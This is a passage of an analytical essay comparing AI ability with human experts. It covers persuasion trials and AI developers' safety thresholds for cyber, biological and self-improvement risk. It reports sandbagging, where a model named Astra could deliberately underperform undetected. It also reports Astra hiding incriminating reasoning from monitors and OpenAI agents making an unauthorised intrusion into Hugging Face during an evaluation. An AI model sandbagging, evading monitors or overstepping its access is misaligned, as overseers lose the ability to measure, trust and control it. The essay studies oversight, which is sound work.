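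But the lead seems to come mostly from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

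Here, "beyond expert" means that the AI could give a stranger far more material in 15 minutes of typing than an expert could. That advantage matters to anyone running a campaign, but it doesn't show that the AI had a better sense of what would convince someone. A team of debaters with prepared paragraphs might have matched it. No such team took part, and the experiment disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI text.

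In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, while conversations with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the claim that AI was over three times as effective is only approximate. The canvassers also had to type, and they may be better at persuading people by talking.

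The people being persuaded limited how long these effects lasted. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. The AI's lead was also smaller among people who already leaned towards the proposal, perhaps because they had less room to move further towards it.

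A more persuasive AI will face the same limits and some new ones. People can stop reading, avoid conversations with strangers, or hear the other side from an equally good system. If two campaigns both use the best model, much of what each gains may cancel out, whereas a mathematician's proof keeps its value even if a rival has the same software.

### Whether strength in one field carries over

A gain in one narrow domain could carry over to others through the skill itself or through the method that produced it. With AlphaZero, the method carried over much better than the skill. DeepMind used the same learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. The chess network's strength was no help at Go or at more distant tasks such as reading X-rays. DeepMind later adapted the method to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices.

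After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind it should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", as thezvi reports, and that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Such uranium is not yet a weapon, but the same process may lead to one.

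Much depends on what testing an idea involves. A proof checker such as Lean can definitively check a proof at little expense, so a system can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work. A new way of training language models can also be tested, but a full test may take months and be very expensive, and small tests can mislead. Testing a new cancer drug may take ten years. All three belong to Yudkowsky's category, but a method that needs thousands of tests would work very differently in each.

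Wang argues that models must be capable of automating AI research because it is less demanding than the Riemann proof, which he calls the pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment. He thinks the remaining obstacles to AI outperforming the best people in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than a lack of intelligence. He therefore warns that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

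This assumes that tasks come in roughly the same order of difficulty for machines as for people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes how poorly machines fit on a single scale of intelligence. Narrow AI ranks below us on that scale because it does so few things, even though it does some of them better than we can. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The uneven success of OpenAI's agents at different kinds of research work also suggests that the order of difficulty differs for machines.

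Wang's remaining hurdles may also make up most of the work. Suppose a research project spends 30% of its time on thinking and 70% on waiting for experiments. A system that thought instantly but ran the same experiments would finish only 1.4 times as fast. If it also chose experiments well enough to need only half as many, it would finish 2.9 times as fast. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The answer depends largely on how many experiments good judgement can replace.

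Gary Marcus, the best-known critic who thinks mathematics may be a special case, wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (October 2026) that OpenAI's new proofs could be a real step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". Nobody outside the company could tell which, because it hadn't disclosed how the system worked or how often it failed. That complaint is fair, and it counts equally against people who are sure the methods will generalise.

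In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Marcus wrote that the proof had needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, which AGI would not have needed. He is right that Alpöge set the direction. He also criticized the proof for being 250,000 pages long, but Alpöge gave that length as a joke. The earlier result on 67.2% of the zeros needed much less guidance. By Anthropic's account, a software developer told Claude to work on the hypothesis, told it to try again after its first 650 ideas had failed, and otherwise mostly encouraged it. So AI may not need such expert guidance for long, although the earlier result was easier and doesn't prove this.

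Evidence could distinguish these views, because they make different predictions. If Yudkowsky is right, AI should improve fastest at tasks with quick, reliable tests, however hard people find them. If Wang is right, it should soon do well at anything people find easier than the Riemann hypothesis, once it has the necessary know-how and tools. If mathematics is a special case, even other testable fields should lag behind it. The most informative tasks are therefore ones that are easy for people but hard to test, such as planning a wedding, and ones outside mathematics that are hard for people but testable, such as designing an enzyme that works in the laboratory.

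A company could also run a direct experiment by giving one of two copies of a model extra training on formal proofs alone, then testing both on forecasting, contract law and experimental design. If the extra training improved all of these, the skill itself would have carried over. If it improved only mathematics, but the same method worked again when the company trained on laboratory results, only the method would have carried over. Companies have probably done something similar in private, but Marcus's complaint about disclosure applies here too.

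### Counting in gaps between people

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has tried to define levels of ability at AI research. *AI 2027* (2025) says that a company has a "superhuman coder" if 5% of its computing power could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition is mostly about speed and numbers, so an AI that wrote code no better than the best engineer would qualify. Such an AI could be at expert level in quality but far faster and cheaper than people.

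The project's "superintelligent AI researcher" must also exceed the company's best human researcher in quality, by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher. Unlike a percentile, this measure can show how far the AI exceeds the best person. It also adjusts to the field, since a margin that is large in one field may be trivial in another.

How productive the AI must be under this definition depends on the scale used to measure the gap. Suppose the best researcher produces ten times as much as the median one, which is roughly what Shockley's figures suggest. If we subtract, the gap is nine median researchers' output, and the AI needs an output of 10 + 2 × 9 = 28, or 2.8 times the best human's. If we use ratios, the gap is a factor of ten, and the AI needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, or 100 times the best human's.

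Chess has an agreed scale, but how close engines are to the threshold depends on whom we count as the median professional. If a typical professional is a grandmaster rated 2500, the gap to the human record of 2882 is 382 points and the threshold is 3646. AI Impacts reports that the top engine on a Swedish list was rated 3558 in 2020, which is close to that threshold if the two rating lists are comparable. But AI Impacts also quotes 2200 as professional level. That would put the threshold at 4246, which no engine could reach if Friedel is right in guessing that an unbeatable machine would be rated about 4000.

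A company could change the threshold by hiring. If replacing its weaker staff doubled the median researcher's output, the ratio between best and median would fall from ten to five. The AI would then need to produce 250 times as much as the old median researcher instead of 1,000, although neither the AI nor the best human had changed. Second Thoughts points out that differences in output also reflect opportunity, experience and how well people work with others, so the gap in ability may be smaller than the gap in results.

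The unit works better when it refers to a measured task. Suppose a company gives each researcher the same budget for experiments and asks them to make training a model cheaper. The median researcher cuts the cost by 5% and the best by 20%. The AI would have to cut it by 50% if we compare results by subtraction, or by about 43% if we compare them by ratios. These figures are close enough for the definition to be useful, and the company could test whether an AI had met it.

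## Safety thresholds at expert level and beyond it

AI companies also compare their models with experts to decide when an ability has become dangerous. Several publish frameworks listing the abilities that would make them add safeguards or stop development, and most of these thresholds are near expert level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of ability, High and Critical, for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself. A High ability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, while a Critical one could open a new route "with no ready precedent". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes between existing chemical or biological weapons and new ones. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports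 it publishes with its models, call the corresponding thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Secure the model, and add safeguards against misuse before release and against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
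| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI High, biology | Help a novice make a known threat | Secure the model and add safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI Critical, biology | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
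| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use existing weapons | Block dangerous requests, vet users who need exceptions, and protect the model from theft |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | Apply similar protections to more uses, and advise governments on the likeliest threats |

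Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For CB-2, it recommends security that would stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but it says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Crossing CB-2 therefore changes Anthropic's firm obligations less than crossing the Critical threshold changes OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind's thresholds are harder to compare with expert level. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the thresholds for biology and cybersecurity depended on whether a model's help to attackers would add to expected harm on a severe scale.

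### Where the lines depart from expert level

CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology concern what a novice can do with the model's help. A model well below expert level could reach these thresholds if the knowledge is already written down and the novice mainly needs help finding and understanding it. But a model that answers written questions better than any virologist might not reach them if novices fail because they have never learned to handle laboratory equipment.

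CB-2 is the threshold closest to expert level. To meet it, a model has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic estimates that perhaps a few hundred people have this expertise. A less capable model can meet OpenAI's Critical level for biology, since it may help an expert do something new without being as good as the expert.

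In cybersecurity, the Critical level depends on how hard the targets are, how many the model can attack, and how little human help it needs. The best human specialists also find unknown flaws in hardened systems, so a Critical model may be no better than they are at attacking any one system, but it can work on many at once.

OpenAI's only threshold that explicitly requires more than human ability is the Critical level for self-improvement. A model reaches it by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or by letting OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's version is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Measuring the rate of progress doesn't require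 anyone to judge a superhuman researcher's ideas, but the result comes late. If each generation took four weeks and it took three months to confirm that the threshold had been crossed, OpenAI would have built about three new generations by then.

### Evidence for the lower lines

To test whether a model helps novices, researchers can give it to some and not to others. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices. Both groups attempted a workflow of laboratory tasks that stood in for work with viruses. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

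The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of that group grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

These results are decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no important help. Few people completed the workflow, so detecting even a doubling of the 6.6% rate by the usual statistical standard would have taken about 320 people per group, and the trial had fewer than 80. The models have also improved since then. OpenAI's definition is about how much a model adds to the tools of 2021, whereas the comparison group had the internet of 2025.

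In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. An attacker doesn't need a reliable model if failed attempts take few resources and go unnoticed. At a success rate of 30%, ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

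The simulation had no defenders trying to detect and stop the attack, so these results are better evidence about OpenAI's High level than about its Critical level. The 20 hours are also an estimate, not a measured human baseline. Still, the test shows that a model can complete a long piece of professional work by itself.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and continued testing. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had crossed the threshold.

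Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, so the test could not measure how much further its ability went. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, so it assembled 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found other unknown flaws and turned them into working exploits.

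Testers can check whether Astra's exploits work even if no expert could have matched them, much as Lean checks a proof. But the definition also requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and someone has to decide how many is "many". OpenAI chose the interpretation that required more safeguards, which makes its conclusion easier to trust.

Biology has no comparable check for the upper thresholds. Nobody could responsibly make a new pathogen to find out whether a model's design works, so testers must rely on harmless substitutes and experts' opinions of the model's plans. As in Manheim's medical example, the experts might mark a correct answer as a mistake, and a dangerous model would then look safe.

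### Deciding that a threshold has not been crossed

A single impressive result can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to use it. Even if a model fails 50 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could be as high as 6%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts could expect six successes.

Models may also hide what they can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors and found that it could deliberately underperform undetected. OpenAI had no evidence in those tests that Astra did this of its own accord, but a low score is less reassuring from a model with this ability. The *Preparedness Framework* tells testers to find a method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

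Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

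Anthropic's judgements about weapons have also become less reassuring. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's definitions, the company thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic put the models over CB-1 but not CB-2, according to gentic.news. The company also wrote in the card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

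That admission is consistent with the judgement on CB-2. A model that cut a weapons team's work from four years to two would help it enormously, but the team might still need a world-leading specialist. Whether such a model crosses the threshold depends on how the threshold is defined, but governments would probably want to know about it either way.

Gentic.news argues that because the CB-2 threshold is hard to measure, companies are biased towards deciding that a model hasn't crossed it, and suggests intermediate warning levels. The argument about bias seems right for any company that waits for proof. A company can avoid this bias by treating uncertainty as a reason for safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Anthropic did the same in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections although it wasn't sure the model needed them.

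### Whether to be strict at expert level

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says a model can add to cyber risk by lowering barriers for attackers or increasing the impact of attacks. An expert-level model can lower those barriers even if it does nothing a specialist couldn't do.

Suppose 300 people in the world know how to design a certain weapon, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to do it. The chance that at least one of them is willing is about 26%. Now suppose a model gives the same knowledge to a million people, of whom 1 in 100,000 would be willing. About ten people would then have both the knowledge and the will. Most of them would lack money or a laboratory, but the danger could rise a great deal even if the model never surpassed the specialists.

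Prices also fall quickly. Eight weeks after OpenAI first designated a model as Critical, it released a much cheaper one, GPT-6.1 Terra, that also met the cybersecurity threshold. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra. It also reports OpenAI's claim that Terra matched Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token (a short piece of text).

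Low prices let attackers try many times, so even a high refusal rate may not be enough by itself. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten such requests were independent, Astra would still have about a 59% chance of complying with at least one. OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers and account reviews, so this is not the chance that an attack would succeed.

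The strongest practical argument for acting early is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. This serious, unauthorised attack happened before OpenAI had designated any model as Critical, the upper threshold, and Astra was not involved.

### Whether to keep the strictest measures for later

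Strict safeguards can hinder defenders too. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to slow or stop some legitimate work, such as finding flaws in order to fix them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. If attackers already have similar tools, withholding them from defenders can make everyone less safe.

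Monitoring also takes a lot of computing, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates at about 20% of the amount used by the activity being monitored. The company had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. If it had to take these measures for every model that matched a professional at something dangerous, it might have fewer resources for the few that posed a new kind of risk.

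In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* proposed minimal extra regulation for almost all uses of AI at about the level that then existed, and different treatment for superintelligence. People already have defences against known threats, but those defences may not work against a new pathogen. Experts can still understand an expert-level system's work well enough to find its mistakes, which may not be true of a system far beyond that level.

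These arguments conflict less when we consider each measure's purpose. Limits on access help when a model could give many people an expert's skills, but not when the model itself causes harm during training, before any outsider has used it. A halt to development addresses that second risk, but is too drastic to use whenever a model reaches expert level. OpenAI's framework roughly follows this division. It restricts release at its High threshold, and both release and development at its Critical threshold.

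The Hugging Face incident showed that the division left a gap, because models below the Critical level could also do damage inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These precautions seem sensible at expert level, since they restrict a model's opportunities to do harm without denying the public its benefits.

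### Companies as judges of their own models

A company that decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold has a conflict of interest, because the people involved would know that a delay could cost the company money. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

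Companies can also change the thresholds. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2. The old wording concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called this a clarification, and the new wording may well describe the intended danger better. But a model could help an expert-backed team a lot without replacing the specialist, so the new threshold looks harder to cross. The next month, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had not crossed it. The timing isn't evidence of bad faith, but suspicion would be easier to dismiss if someone outside the company had approved the change.

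Developers can also change what they commit to do when a model crosses a safety threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The company now argues that pausing on its own could let less careful developers set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model when necessary if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

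Outside testing is the usual reply to these concerns. The UK institute's simulation and METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 produced results that the developer didn't have to score. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra. An outside tester has less reason to prefer a particular answer, but it usually depends on the developer for access and may not have enough time to get a model's best performance.

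Anthropic's policy sets good standards for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, Anthropic must show them nearly all of the unredacted report, and they can publish their disagreements. But the policy guarantees a full review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, although a separate trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review.

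Anthropic acknowledges that third parties would ideally decide which developers need to prove their models safe, and whether the proof is good enough. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 30 November for a law requiring risk assessments and independent testing. Such a law would remove some of the conflict of interest in developers judging their own models, but testers would still need a way to recognise a dangerous design that no expert understands.

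### A limit relative to people

OpenAI said in August that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework*, but in late October it was still applying the version from April 2025. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, it made a broader proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved.

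According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal rests on the concern that a system far beyond expert level could escape people's control if they no longer understood what it was doing, even if it tried to do what they wanted. On this view, better alignment does not remove the need for a limit.

To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *n* pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*, its perplexity is

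(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

For two pieces with probabilities of ½ and ⅛, this is 4, so the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely options. A lower number is better.

Perplexity can be measured without experts to mark the answers, so it can still be used to track improvement after a model has passed every human. But it is an odd basis for a limit set relative to human ability, because a perplexity of 4 doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than a virologist at virology. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values that OpenAI has published. The proposal doesn't specify how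 anyone would enforce the limits.

OpenAI wants the first limit to depend mainly on whether developers can still monitor a model reliably. Astra is an example of why this might be more useful than another measure of ability. It followed safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was also better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Developers can test their monitors by telling a model to misbehave and counting how often the monitors catch it, but the staged misbehaviour has to resemble real misbehaviour.
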